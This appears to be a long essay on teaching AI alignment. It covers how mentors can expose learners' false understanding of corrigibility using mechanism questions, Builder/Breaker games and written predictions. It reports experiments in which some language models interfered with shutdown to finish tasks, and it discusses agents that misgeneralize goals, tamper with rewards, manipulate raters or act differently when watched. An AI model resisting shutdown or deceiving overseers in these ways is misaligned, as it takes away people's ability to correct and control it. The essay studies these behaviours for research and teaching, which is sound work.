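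A better way to find out is to stop using the word and ask about cases. In an unrelated argument about moral facts, Harms pretended to be an alien who didn't know words like "moral", replaced them with "untranslatable" in the other person's explanation, and asked what they meant. A mentor could do something similar with two students who disagree about whether an AI is corrigible. Before they define anything, each student writes down whether she would be satisfied with the AI's behavior in several cases:

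- It stops when told to but doesn't mention that a second copy is still running.
- It notices that its shutdown button is broken and carries on working.
- It shuts down properly, but first talks its user out of a correction she was about to make.

Each student then writes a definition of corrigibility and applies it to the same cases. If her definition allows something she said she wouldn't accept, she has found a gap in her own understanding. If each definition fits its author's judgments but the two definitions differ, the students mean different things and can use two words. If the definitions also match each other but the students still disagree about whether a certain training method would produce such an AI, they have an ordinary disagreement about how AI works.

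The learner has to define corrigibility before she sees the cases, because if she sees a counterexample first, she can adjust her definition and feel that she had meant this all along. To find out whether she was under an illusion, the mentor also has to ask her beforehand how well she thinks she understands corrigibility.

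## Does asking for a mechanism expose false clarity?

A mentor can ask for a mechanism by repeating "How does that step happen?" until the learner either gives a term instead of describing the step or admits that she doesn't know. The following exchange is invented.

A learner says that we could make an AI system corrigible by rewarding it whenever it accepts a correction. The mentor asks how the reward would do that. She answers that training strengthens whatever made the system accept the correction, which is roughly how reinforcement learning works. The mentor asks what made it accept. "It was being corrigible," she says. Her last answer is circular, even though it sounds like an explanation, because she thinks of a corrigible system as one that accepts corrections.

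The mentor asks again, and she tries "It wanted people to stay in control." The mentor asks how training would strengthen that motive rather than another that would also have made the system accept corrections. She imagines a system that accepts corrections only for the sake of the reward. It would behave the same way in training and get the same rewards, so she says she doesn't know.

She now knows which step is missing. When the word "corrigible" stood in for that step, she could have repeated her proposal for months without noticing the gap.

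The mentor could have kept asking, but even people who understand a subject well eventually run out of answers. A mentor can reasonably stop when the answers no longer affect the learner's conclusion. The learner probably can't say how a computer chip multiplies two numbers, and although training depends on that, her conclusion would be the same however the chip does it. Her conclusion does depend on why the system accepted the correction, because a system that accepts corrections only to get reward may stop once it finds an easier way to get it.

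*How people detect incomplete explanations* proposes that people consider an explanation complete when they can fit it into a single mental model. A chain in which A causes B and B causes C should then seem more complete than an explanation in which one cause has two effects. If this is right, it may help explain why the learner's proposal felt finished. She gave a single chain, "Reward strengthens corrigibility, and corrigibility makes the system accept corrections", and left out that the same reward could also strengthen a desire for reward. Asking "What else would that cause?" as well as "How?" may therefore help, though nobody has tested this on alignment learners.

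### Building plans and breaking them

Researchers can question each other's plans in a similar way by playing Builder/Breaker, where Builder proposes plans and Breaker looks for ways they could fail. Abram Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, took the two roles from a document on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. The document explains its research method through an imaginary dialogue between them. Demski thinks the method is to some extent just the ordinary method of philosophy, but that writing it out makes it clearer. He prefers to treat it as a cooperative game in which both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe, with Builder guarding against overlooking a good plan and Breaker against accepting a bad one.

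Builder should state the argument's assumptions clearly, make as few as possible and choose the most plausible ones available. Every step of the reasoning should be sound, and the conclusion should be a meaningful guarantee of safety. People easily underestimate how much the number of assumptions matters. If a plan needs five independent assumptions and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

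Having several arguments for the same plan helps. Demski imagines three assumptions and three arguments, each relying on a different pair of assumptions. If one assumption fails, one argument still holds. With the same 90% chance for each assumption, at least one argument holds about 97% of the time, compared with 81% for a single argument that needs two assumptions. He warns that such counts can easily become meaningless, because people can always find more "arguments" by lowering their standards.

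Breaker looks for implausible assumptions and for holes in the reasoning. The learner's proposal assumes that people can tell whether a system has accepted a correction. Breaker might attack this assumption by describing a system that changes its behavior while someone is watching and changes it back later. Even if that case is unlikely, it may suggest many similar ones that together are too likely to ignore. To find a hole, Breaker grants all the assumptions and looks for a case in which the plan still fails, such as the system that accepts corrections only for the reward. Breaker only has to show that Builder's argument doesn't rule this case out, not that it will happen. Builder then has to give a more detailed argument or state another assumption.

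The hole in the learner's proposal is very common. Demski points out that feedback consistent with what we want to teach also fits a detailed model of how people produce the feedback. A system that has such a model and takes good feedback as its goal may manipulate the people who give the feedback or take control of its own reward signal (wireheading).

Builder has a possible answer, which Demski takes from a paper by Everitt and colleagues. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system gets feedback only on the situation it is in, so nothing it experiences can contradict the idea that its goal is whatever number the reward circuit puts out. If people could also rate imagined situations, they could give a low rating to one in which the system tampers with its reward. Breaker can reply that the system might then manipulate the raters. Neither player has a working plan at this point, but a learner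 who has followed the exchange can say what "reward it for being corrigible" leaves unsolved, and why one sensible repair doesn't quite solve it.

People who read only Breaker's side may acquire false clarity too. Demski says he could easily forgive someone for concluding from the literature that alignment researchers are confident that reinforcement learners will wirehead. The counterexample is meant to show only that rewards can't rule out wireheading. If somebody proposed a plan that relied on wireheading, Breaker would ask what happens if the system doesn't wirehead. So when a learner says "reinforcement learning leads to wireheading", a mentor should ask her how, just as if she had proposed a plan.

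In the ELK document, any counterexample counts, however improbable, because the aim is to solve the problem in the worst case. Demski also lets Builder argue that a plan will probably work. Suppose a plan fails only if every coin in a set lands tails. With ten coins, that happens about once in a thousand tries, which may be too often if failure means catastrophe. With billions of coins, Breaker's counterexample is still possible but too unlikely to worry about.

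Demski expects the game to start informally and become more technical. Early on, a good counterexample undermines a plan's central idea and rules out many similar plans. If Breaker can object only to a technical detail, that is usually good news for Builder, since it suggests the plan is plausible enough to need the details. As the players try to add those details, they repeatedly have trouble with words such as "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs". Demski sees deconfusion as a response to this problem.

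He suggests playing the game with avoiding catastrophe from AI as the goal, until you have a vague but plausible plan in plain English. You then ask which terms you would have to define more rigorously before you could add details or judge the plan, try to define them, and see whether the definitions depend on other terms that also confuse you. Someone who arrives at "agent" this way already has a use for a definition, whereas Shimi had no such use when he wrote his formulas for goal-directedness.

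The exercise may also show that a plan can work without a definition. Demski's example is quantilizers, AI systems that choose at random among the better actions instead of always taking the best one. They offer a guarantee about catastrophes while assuming very little about what a catastrophe is. For example, a quantilizer might start with a long list of actions that a careful person might take, one in a million of which would be catastrophic. It ranks them by how well they would accomplish its task and picks one at random from the top tenth. In the worst case, all the catastrophic actions are in the top tenth, where they make up one in 100,000. The chance of catastrophe is therefore at most ten times what it would be if the system picked at random from the whole list, whatever "catastrophe" means.

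Somebody still has to find a list safe enough to start from, and the guarantee weakens as the system picks from a smaller top fraction of it. If the system picked from only the top millionth, every action there could be catastrophic. But a learner who assumed she had to define "catastrophe" first could learn from the mechanism that she doesn't.

### Breaking whole plans many times

Playing once or twice may not be enough. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen tells newcomers to play Builder/Breaker perhaps five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. They could break five proposals, do something else for a while, come up with one or two of their own, and then break those and some more from the literature. He considers this among the most important advice in a long list, which he says he wrote quickly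 and without giving evidence. He has worked on these problems for about a decade but doesn't know how successful his mentoring has been.

Benson-Tilsen recommends that beginners mainly try to break proposals for a complete safe AI, because people who work only on components won't learn about shell games. In a shell game, the difficulty moves from one part of a plan to another, so each part looks manageable on its own. Suppose a learner proposes an AI with a planner that suggests actions and a guard that vetoes dangerous ones. We ask how the planner comes up with safe actions, and she says it doesn't have to, because the guard will veto the unsafe ones. We ask how the guard recognizes danger, and she says the planner describes its actions honestly. We ask what makes the planner honest, and she says the guard vetoes anything it catches the planner lying about. Each answer sounds like a mechanism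 because it describes one thing acting on another. We have to ask all three questions to see that the guard and the planner's honesty depend on each other.

When an idea fails, Benson-Tilsen advises people to draw a very broad conclusion, such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then argue against it. The conclusion will often be wrong, but it gives them something to test. The learner in the invented exchange might conclude that no reward scheme can make a system corrigible unless we can look inside the system to see why it behaves as it does. Her mentor could then play Builder and look for an exception. For example, what a system learned before any rewards might make one motive much more likely than the others.

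His notes to mentors are also consistent with asking "How does that step happen?" For very motivated learners, he recommends firm advice that is as abstract as possible, so they have room to find new ways of thinking. He compares this to a climbing coach who tells a climber to try a wider variety of methods instead of telling her where to put her foot. Similarly, a mentor can ask "how?" without supplying the missing step or even knowing it.

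Mentors can also undo the benefit of asking for a mechanism by sending the learner to an authority. Benson-Tilsen generally advises against telling people to defer to a particular person on a key question, because they will learn to defer to somebody. If the mentor in the exchange had said that a certain researcher has shown why rewards don't work, the learner might have replaced one label with another.

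A learner can also avoid a request for a mechanism. Benson-Tilsen describes people who respond to a lesson by asking what alignment is. He thinks such questions are important and have no satisfactory answers, but that people often ask them because they challenge the assumptions that are easiest to question, and so avoid hearing what someone is trying to teach them. Someone who responds to every "how?" by asking what an agent is may be doing the same.

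### Whether "how" works better than "why"

This advice comes from experience and argument. We have to turn to research on politics for a controlled comparison of the two questions. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) compared people who explained how a policy works with people who listed reasons for their opinion of it.

In the first experiment, 198 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk rated how well they understood six policies, such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. All of them then explained two of the policies, and their average rating of how well they understood those two fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a scale of 1 to 7.

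People's opinions also became slightly less extreme. The researchers measured extremity as the distance from the neutral midpoint of another seven-point scale, so scores ranged from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28. The other 111 gave their opinions only afterwards and averaged 1.19, so the difference doesn't depend on people revising an earlier answer.

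In the second experiment, the researchers analyzed answers from 112 people, of whom 47 were asked to explain how policies work and 65 were asked to list reasons for their positions. People's ratings of their own understanding fell in both groups, but significantly more among those asked to explain. The smaller fall in the reasons group came mainly from people who couldn't think of any reason. Opinions became more moderate only in the group asked to explain.

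In a third experiment, people could donate a 20-cent bonus to a group campaigning for or against a policy. Among those who started with the strongest opinions, people who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than people who had explained the policy.

Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people can often give reasons without knowing much, because a reason can be a value, a general principle or something they have heard. The same seems true in alignment. A learner asked why corrigibility matters can say that powerful systems might be dangerous, which is a sensible reason but requires no knowledge of how a corrigible system works. She has to describe a mechanism if she is asked how a system would notice that its user was about to correct it, and what it would do next.

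"Why" questions can also be useful. Fisher and Keil later found that people's ratings fell clearly after they wrote the best case they could for their own positions, which takes more effort than listing reasons. The contrast may therefore depend on how demanding the question is, as well as on whether it asks for a mechanism.

Later researchers could not reproduce the effect on opinions. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. Explaining policies again lowered people's ratings of their own understanding but did not make their opinions less extreme. *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong, using more controversial issues,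 and found that opinions were more extreme when people explained their understanding of a policy.

FORRT's replication atlas lists both attempts to replicate *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* as failures. That is fair for the paper's main claim, about extremism. But Crawford and Ruscio did find a fall in rated understanding, which matters more to a mentor. This fall alone doesn't show that asking for a mechanism works better than asking for reasons, since people might also have lowered their ratings after listing reasons. The evidence for that comparison in Fernbach and colleagues' second experiment comes from fairly few people.

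The replications also suggest that a mentor shouldn't expect a learner to become less convinced of a claim when she finds she can't explain it. She may admit that she can't explain how an advanced AI would come to resist shutdown, and remain just as sure that it would. She may have other grounds for her belief, such as trust in people who have studied the question, so she isn't necessarily being stubborn. A mentor who judges the conversation by whether she softened her opinion may think it failed, even though she found the gap in her understanding.

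In the nine experiments of *Reflecting on explanatory ability* (Johnson, Murphy and Messer, 2016), participants briefly considered how well they could explain something step by step, with each step causing the next, just before rating their understanding of it. This reduced overrating nearly as much as writing a full explanation and took a twentieth of the time. Among objects, it worked only for highly complex ones, but it also worked for policies. According to a summary in the magazine The Psychologist, it made people's attitudes to policies more moderate too, though that result looks less secure after the failed replications of Fernbach's work.

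The researchers found that reflection worked partly by getting people to judge quickly how complex an object is. They tested and rejected two other explanations, that participants were becoming more cautious in general or that they were silently composing explanations. If people mainly notice that something is complicated, they can correct an inflated rating without finding out which step they are missing. They might not correct their rating for corrigibility at all, because "it lets people correct it" doesn't sound complicated. Reflection therefore seems most useful to someone reading alone, who could ask herself before closing a post whether she could write out the steps. If she has any doubt, she still has to write them out to find the gap.

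Explaining can also help people learn, apart from any effect on how they rate themselves. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 64 research reports, Bisra and colleagues found that students prompted to explain the material to themselves did better on average by about 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 71st percentile. But researchers measure such gains with tests that have correct answers. A learner who explains corrigibility to herself has no such test and might become more fluent in a mistaken account, which is a good reason for someone else to play Breaker.

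### Turner's objection to Builder/Breaker

Alex Turner, who lost a lot of time to misleading words like "reward", thought Builder/Breaker could mislead people too. In a comment on Demski's post, he complained that it encourages researchers to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and have lost touch with the real problem.

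Turner gave the example of training an AI to care about diamonds. Suppose it first learns from a large amount of ordinary data and by imitating people, and then gets a reward for approaching diamonds but not other objects. Breaker will say it might learn to care about the reward itself. But Turner guesses that such a system wouldn't start out with a detailed model of its own training. If the earliest rewards strengthen its concept of a diamond, it will soon earn rewards reliably by pursuing diamonds, and training will then do little to build a desire for reward.

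Turner admitted that this argument might fail. He objected to concluding from the counterexample that simple reinforcement learning can't work, instead of asking under what conditions a system would learn to model its feedback so precisely. Researchers could investigate this by finding the concepts that guide a system's decisions after imitation learning and observing how rewards change those concepts' influence. If experiments could answer this question, Breaker might lead people to abandon a good approach too early and design something far more complicated to avoid a danger that doesn't exist.

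Demski replied that Builder can answer a counterexample with this kind of argument. He compared the game to a tree search, in which people follow the most promising branches first and return to the others when they get stuck. If Breaker finds a testable assumption, Builder can test it next. But Demski admitted that he was biased against relying on such experiments, because he didn't see how to generalize confidently from today's systems to much more capable ones.

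Turner partly conceded. He sketched a dialogue in which Builder defends reinforcement learning and Breaker asks which training algorithm Builder means, and he agreed that a game like that would be productive. He said he had been criticizing the process as he remembered people practicing it, and didn't know much about how Demski practiced it. He also confirmed that most of his point was that experiments can settle some of what the players argue about.

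Their disagreement about diamonds then became much more precise. Demski thought Turner's guess was reasonable for smaller networks. But a large enough network might contain, by chance, a small part that already models the training process and aims for reward. Training would then have to favor the part that cares about diamonds over the part that cares about reward. Turner expected it to, because he thought caring about diamonds would be simpler and training would mostly move in simpler directions. Demski called this a crux for him. If someone had a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded systems that model their training, he would consider one of the main worries about deceptive AI basically solved. As far as he knew, people had tried to make that argument work, but nobody had succeeded.

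Turner also thought Demski's argument proved too much. It would apply to any training objective, even a hypothetical perfect one, and so imply that no objective is safe. Turner didn't believe that, and he didn't think Demski did either.

They started with a complaint about method and ended with a specific question about what training strengthens, where the learner in the invented exchange also got stuck. Turner's warning still seems right for learners, who will find it easier to memorize a counterexample than to work out when it applies. A mentor can guard against this by making Breaker explain too. If a learner rejects a plan because "the AI would manipulate its feedback", she should say how the AI would come to understand the feedback and what we would expect to see if it hadn't.

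### Understanding something without being able to explain it

Someone who can't give a mechanism may still understand the thing, contrary to what all of this assumes. Besides Faraday, Soares's 2018 text on deconfusion gives the example of Archimedes. Soares says he intuited his way to useful work in calculus thousands of years before anyone turned it into a formal subject that people could pass on.

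Soares doesn't describe this work, but Archimedes's own account of how he found the volume of a sphere survives. In modern notation, he compared a sphere of radius $r$ with a cone and a cylinder that both have height $2r$ and base radius $2r$. The tip of the cone touches the top of the sphere. At a distance $x$ below that point, a thin horizontal slice through each solid has the area

$$\text{sphere: } \pi(2rx - x^2) \qquad \text{cone: } \pi x^2 \qquad \text{cylinder: } 4\pi r^2$$

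The slices of the sphere and the cone have a total area of $2\pi rx$. Archimedes imagined hanging them from one arm of a lever, at a distance $2r$ from the pivot, with the cylinder's slice at a distance $x$ on the other arm. They balance, because $2\pi rx \times 2r = 4\pi r^2 \times x$. Since this is true of every set of slices, the whole solids balance too. The cylinder's weight acts at its middle, only $r$ from the pivot, so the cylinder must weigh twice as much as the sphere and the cone together. The cylinder's volume is $8\pi r^3$, so the sphere and the cone have a combined volume of $4\pi r^3$. The cone is a third of the cylinder around it, which leaves $4\pi r^3 - \frac{8}{3}\pi r^3 = \frac{4}{3}\pi r^3$ for the sphere.

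If a mentor had asked Archimedes "How does that step happen?", he would have given good answers until the mentor asked why we can treat a solid as a stack of infinitely thin slices. Archimedes knew this was a weak point, so he said that the method didn't amount to a proof and proved the result separately. He is a poor example of someone who understood without being able to explain, because he could explain a great deal and knew which part he couldn't justify. Faraday also explained a great deal in his notes and diagrams, even though he couldn't put his intuition into equations.

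We also remember Faraday and Archimedes because they turned out to be right. We have poorer records of people whose intuitions felt just as strong but led nowhere, so we can't infer from these cases how often a learner who says "I understand it, I just can't explain it" is correct.

Soares gives another example, closer to alignment, of someone in 1998 who had a strong intuition that people should take the risks of AI seriously, but who talked nonsense when trying to answer confused objections. Soares thinks this person's conclusion was right, but that serious scientists would have correctly noticed that the ideas behind it didn't yet make sense. A failed explanation is therefore much stronger evidence about how well someone understands an idea than about whether the idea is true. A mentor who says "you can't explain it, so it's wrong" is making a mistake, and the learner may rightly resent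 it.

Putting thoughts into words might interfere with thinking. In 1993, the psychologists Jonathan Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks reported that people solved fewer insight problems if they had to describe their thinking, while their performance on more analytical problems didn't suffer. Insight problems are puzzles whose solution tends to arrive suddenly, such as how a dealer can tell at once that an ancient coin stamped "544 B.C." is a fake. Nobody alive in that year could have known to count backwards from the birth of Christ. Later experiments have not consistently found this effect. The puzzles also take minutes, whereas someone may think about agency for months, so the research offers only weak support for letting learners think without asking them to explain.

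### When a mentor should wait

A more practical reason to wait is that new ideas are easy to discourage. Benson-Tilsen tells researchers to doubt their own ideas until they find the fundamental reasons those ideas can't work, but adds that he doesn't mean they should "smush" their "butterfly ideas", which are too new and fragile for harsh criticism. He recommends alternating between producing ideas freely and cutting them back, so that each new batch builds on the concepts that survived the last cut. A mentor who demands a mechanism for every idea as soon as it appears would prevent the free production of ideas that this process depends on.

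It seems sensible to wait before asking for a mechanism when a learner presents an idea as a hunch. If she says "I have a feeling that training could make a system like being corrected, but I don't see how", the mentor has no false clarity to expose, because she has already said she doesn't know the mechanism. Asking for an example of how such a system would behave will probably help her more than asking how it works. The mentor can write the hunch down and come back to it in a week or two.

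The mentor should stop waiting and ask for a mechanism when the student starts to rely on the idea. She might use it as a premise in her next argument, post it on a forum as a result, or plan several months of work around it. She may also start to call it clear when all she has done is repeat it. An unexamined hunch does little harm at first, but it gets harder to give up as she builds more on it.

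## Do predictions expose what explanations miss?

A learner can answer a mentor's questions about an explanation that would fit whatever happens next. Suppose researchers train an agent on a video game in which a coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and they reward it only for getting the coin. A learner says the agent "wants the coin". When her mentor asks how it came to want the coin, she says training strengthened whatever in the network led the agent to it, and she can describe how the training algorithm does this.

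If someone now moves the coin and the agent goes after it, she can say training strengthened a desire for the coin. If the agent ignores the coin and runs to the end of the level, she can say training strengthened a desire to reach the end. Her explanation fits both outcomes, so she can't use it to predict which one will happen. She may never notice this, because the explanation will seem right whatever the agent does.

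The mentor can prevent this by asking her, before she sees any results, to write down what she thinks the agent will do when the coin is somewhere else and how sure she is. She writes, "It goes to the coin, 90%."

### What the agent did

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran this experiment with CoinRun, a simple game with monsters and other obstacles. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

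The learner's prediction was wrong, but a more careless version, "It gets the coin in most levels," would have been correct. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a program that just kept moving right, sometimes jumping, got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because the coin was often in its way. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and getting stuck. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Two of the five researchers worked for a company whose training method the paper promotes, but this comparison doesn't depend on that method.

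The learner might now say that the agent wants to reach the wall at the end. Her mentor can ask what it would do if it could walk through the wall. Langosco and colleagues tried this too, and the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached such a wall. They also looked at the critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward is coming. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin did not noticeably change them. The part that chose the moves had apparently learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. The learner had described the agent as wanting one thing, and so had overlooked the possibility that two parts of it could learn different things.

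The coin result is now a standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it, so a learner may give the right answer from memory. A mentor can avoid this by changing a detail. The mentor might ask what happens if 2% of the training levels have the coin in a random place. Langosco and colleagues found that this greatly improved the agent's behavior. The mentor could also ask what happens if the coin moves around during training, but only within the last fifth of each level. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent then also finds coins anywhere else in the level. Someone who remembered only that "agents learn the wrong goal" would probably get both questions wrong.

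### What later experiments add

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek et al. (2025) tested what share of training levels must distinguish two goals for an agent to learn the right one. In one of their three games, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. A level distinguishes "get the cheese" from "go to the corner" if a mouse that heads for the corner could miss out on reward. With standard training, agents in two of the games kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the goals. In the third game, about 1% was enough. A learner who expected the 2% from CoinRun to be enough in every game would have been wrong about two of the three.

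The researchers also tried training agents more often on levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible result. This usually helped, but in a game about collecting keys to open chests, one version did worse than standard training, apparently because it estimated the best possible result badly. The explanation "train it where it does worst" leaves out how the training method finds those levels, and that gap is easy to miss until someone asks about it.

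Brown and Young (2026) made prediction the research problem in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find a colored shape in a maze, and retrained many of them to find a different one. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Preferences from the first stage persisted, even for features that the second goal lacked, though we might expect an agent to pursue only what it was trained on last.

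They also found that shape usually influenced the agents more than color. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The objects were different, so both results can be right. A learner who explains them by saying that "networks learn the simplest feature" has to say beforehand which feature is simplest. Otherwise, she could explain either result equally well.

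Brown and Young built a small mathematical model of how training changes preferences. They fit it to agents trained in one stage, then used it to predict the preferences of agents trained in two stages. This is better evidence that they understand the process than a close fit to results they had already seen would be. They acknowledge that the predictions were imperfect and that they tested only one kind of network and one training algorithm.

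### What a wrong answer costs

The learner also wrote down that she was 90% sure. The Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, combines her answer and her confidence into one number:

$$\text{score} = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability she gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. She gave 90% to something that didn't happen, so she scores $(0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.81$. If she had said 50%, she would have scored 0.25. If the event had happened, her 90% would have scored 0.01.

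Over many questions, the score shows whether her confidence is justified. Suppose she always says 90% but is right only 70% of the time. Her average score is $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$, no better than if she had answered 50% every time. If she had said 70%, her average would have been 0.21, the best she could do without knowing more. Because the error is squared, she can expect her best score when she reports the probability she actually believes. If the penalty were the distance between $p$ and $o$, she would do better by claiming to be 100% sure.

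A mentor can compare a forecast with what happened. In the zipper experiments, when people rated their understanding at 4 out of 7, the researchers could compare that rating only with other ratings or with somebody's judgment of the explanation.

A single forecast still shows very little, since someone whose 90% confidence is justified will be wrong one time in ten. A learner can also be right for a bad reason, such as expecting every AI system to misbehave. The mentor should also ask for her reason, then choose a new case in which it would lead her to a wrong prediction.

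### Two readings of shutdown resistance

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism when shutdown would have kept them from finishing a task. Two explanations fit this result. The models may have been trying to preserve themselves, or they may have put the task first because they were told both to finish it and to allow shutdown, without being told clearly which mattered more.

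Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes three changes to the test, and the two readings predict different results for each. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini.

| Change to the test | If the models have a strong survival drive | If the instructions were ambiguous | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say clearly that shutdown takes priority | Some resistance remains | Resistance stops | No resistance |
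| Also say that the model will be wiped and replaced | Resistance is most likely here | No resistance | No resistance |
| Ask for shutdown only after the task is finished | Some resistance remains | Resistance stops | No resistance |

These results are evidence against a strong survival drive in these models, but the researchers said they couldn't rule out a mild preference for survival. Gemini's reasoning also sometimes included the suspicion that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. A model with a survival drive might have complied because it didn't believe it was in danger.

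One commenter proposed a third reading. The models may recognize that shutdown would stop them from reaching their goal, but prioritize following explicit instructions. This reading predicts the same result in every row of the table, so the experiment can't distinguish it from ambiguity. Another commenter replied that reasoning about one assigned task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation. The first commenter didn't think the difference mattered, because the same reasoning would apply to many other tasks as models became more capable. Someone else suggested training a goal into a model instead of giving it as an instruction, to see whether the model resists shutdown when no instructions conflict.

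Palisade's later paper makes it harder to attribute every model's resistance to ambiguous instructions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Clearer instructions affected the models' behavior, but some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time even when explicitly told not to. The models were also less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put general instructions. A learner who expected models to give system prompt instructions more weight would have predicted the opposite.

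Google DeepMind never claimed its wording would work everywhere, and had found Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than its own. But someone could defend the ambiguity reading against any result by saying the instructions still weren't clear enough. To make a real prediction, a learner has to decide which wording counts as clear before she sees how the models respond.

She could also run the test herself. In December 2025, a participant in a project sprint run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, spent a week trying to replicate Palisade's setup. Adding a page of written predictions to a project like this would take very little time.

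### "Operationalize", but not too early

The learner has to say what would count as wanting the coin before predicting whether an agent "wants the coin". John Wentworth calls this step "Operationalize" in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022). He thinks vague arguments are fairly easy to make, and that most of the value and difficulty is in defining their concepts so that the arguments become robustly correct and useful. His own work on abstraction began with examples and the intuitive idea that abstraction throws away information but keeps whatever is relevant far away. He then spent most of his time looking for a definition that fitted all the examples and let him prove the idea.

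Wentworth warns against staying abstract and never operationalizing anything, but also against operationalizing too early and settling for an ad hoc definition. "It gets the coin in more than half of the levels" is an ad hoc definition of wanting the coin. It is precise and easy to measure, but a program that only moves right also meets it. A better definition would require the agent to get the coin clearly more often than it would if the coin were invisible, or to turn back for a coin it has passed. To see why these are better, the learner first needs the intuition that an agent that wants something will change its path to get it.

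Adam Shimi, whose own formulas for goal-directedness had this problem, commented that there isn't always a right operationalization, and that people can get attached to a neat one and overlook what it leaves out. Wentworth replied that when no right operationalization exists, the concepts were usually confused to begin with. If so, a learner who can't turn her claim into a prediction may have found a problem with the concept and not just with her own understanding. But she may also not have tried enough definitions.

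### Practicing on puzzles

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, has built exercises around written predictions. In one of them, people plan the entire solution to a level of a puzzle game before making a move, and estimate how likely the plan is to work. In early groups, people were 90% sure of plans that failed. After failing once or twice, one man lowered his estimate to 60%. A later group included more experienced AI safety researchers and did better. One person's first plan worked. Another's failed, but that person had given it a suitably low chance of working. A third gave about even odds on each of three attempts and was still surprised every time.

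According to the *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report*, participants in one of Arnold's workshops worked on a hard science question until they were 95% confident of their answer. They also recorded many predictions about how the exercises would go, and spent the second day on their own long-term plans. *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*, a participant's account, describes physics puzzles meant partly to teach people how a fuzzy idea of why something is true feels different from a crisp one. Learning that difference is very close to learning to recognize false clarity.

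There is little evidence that these exercises work. Arnold practiced physics puzzles for two weeks, aiming to be right 95% of the time, and got four out of five right on his final test. But someone who is right 70% of the time would get at least four out of five more than half the time. Nobody seems to have compared people who did the exercises with people who didn't. One reader accepted that the benefits are hard to measure, but questioned whether skill at puzzles carries over to real plans. The reader said it would be convincing if the techniques got people unstuck on big problems they already had.

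The puzzles also have solutions, so they give quick feedback. Someone could learn to give accurate odds on physics questions and still be badly overconfident about corrigibility, where they never find out whether they were right.

### When there is nothing to observe yet

Many claims in alignment are about systems that don't exist. If a learner says that a superintelligent AI would resist shutdown, no experiment on today's models can settle whether she is right. She can predict what current models will do, but a wrong prediction might only show that they differ from the systems she has in mind. Such claims are still meaningful, since people may have to decide how to build these systems before anyone can test them, but mentors need something else for her to predict.

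A learner can predict what a formal model implies and then work it out. Suppose two goals conflict in only 1% of training levels, each level is worth at most 1 point, and training stops once the agent's average is within 0.02 points of the best possible. Will the agent learn the intended goal? She may say yes, because it loses points whenever it pursues the wrong one. But an agent that always pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training could stop without correcting it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar result, that training an agent in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. Neither result implies that the agent will certainly learn the wrong goal, so a learner who predicts that has misunderstood both.

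When someone has built a suitable mathematical model, predicting its consequences is the best substitute, because the mathematics gives the learner a definite answer. Doing this could have helped Max Harms, whose formula turned out to reward an AI for ruining the universe. But it tests only whether she understands the model, and she could correctly predict every consequence of a bad one.

She can also predict how a definition will sort new cases. Langosco and colleagues used a definition of agency that compares two explanations of a path through a grid: that it came from something pursuing a goal, or from a device with fixed responses to what is in front of it. They applied it to four kinds of path:

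- The path leads straight to a goal that is where it was in training.
- The path leads straight to the old location after the goal has moved.
- The path wanders at random until it happens to meet a memorized route, and then follows that route.
- The path leads straight to the goal wherever it is.

A learner who thinks agency means success might expect the definition to give a low probability that an agent produced the second path. But the probability was 0.9999, the same as for the first and last paths, while the wandering path got only 0.07. She would learn that, under this definition, something can count as an agent even if it pursues a goal nobody wanted it to have.

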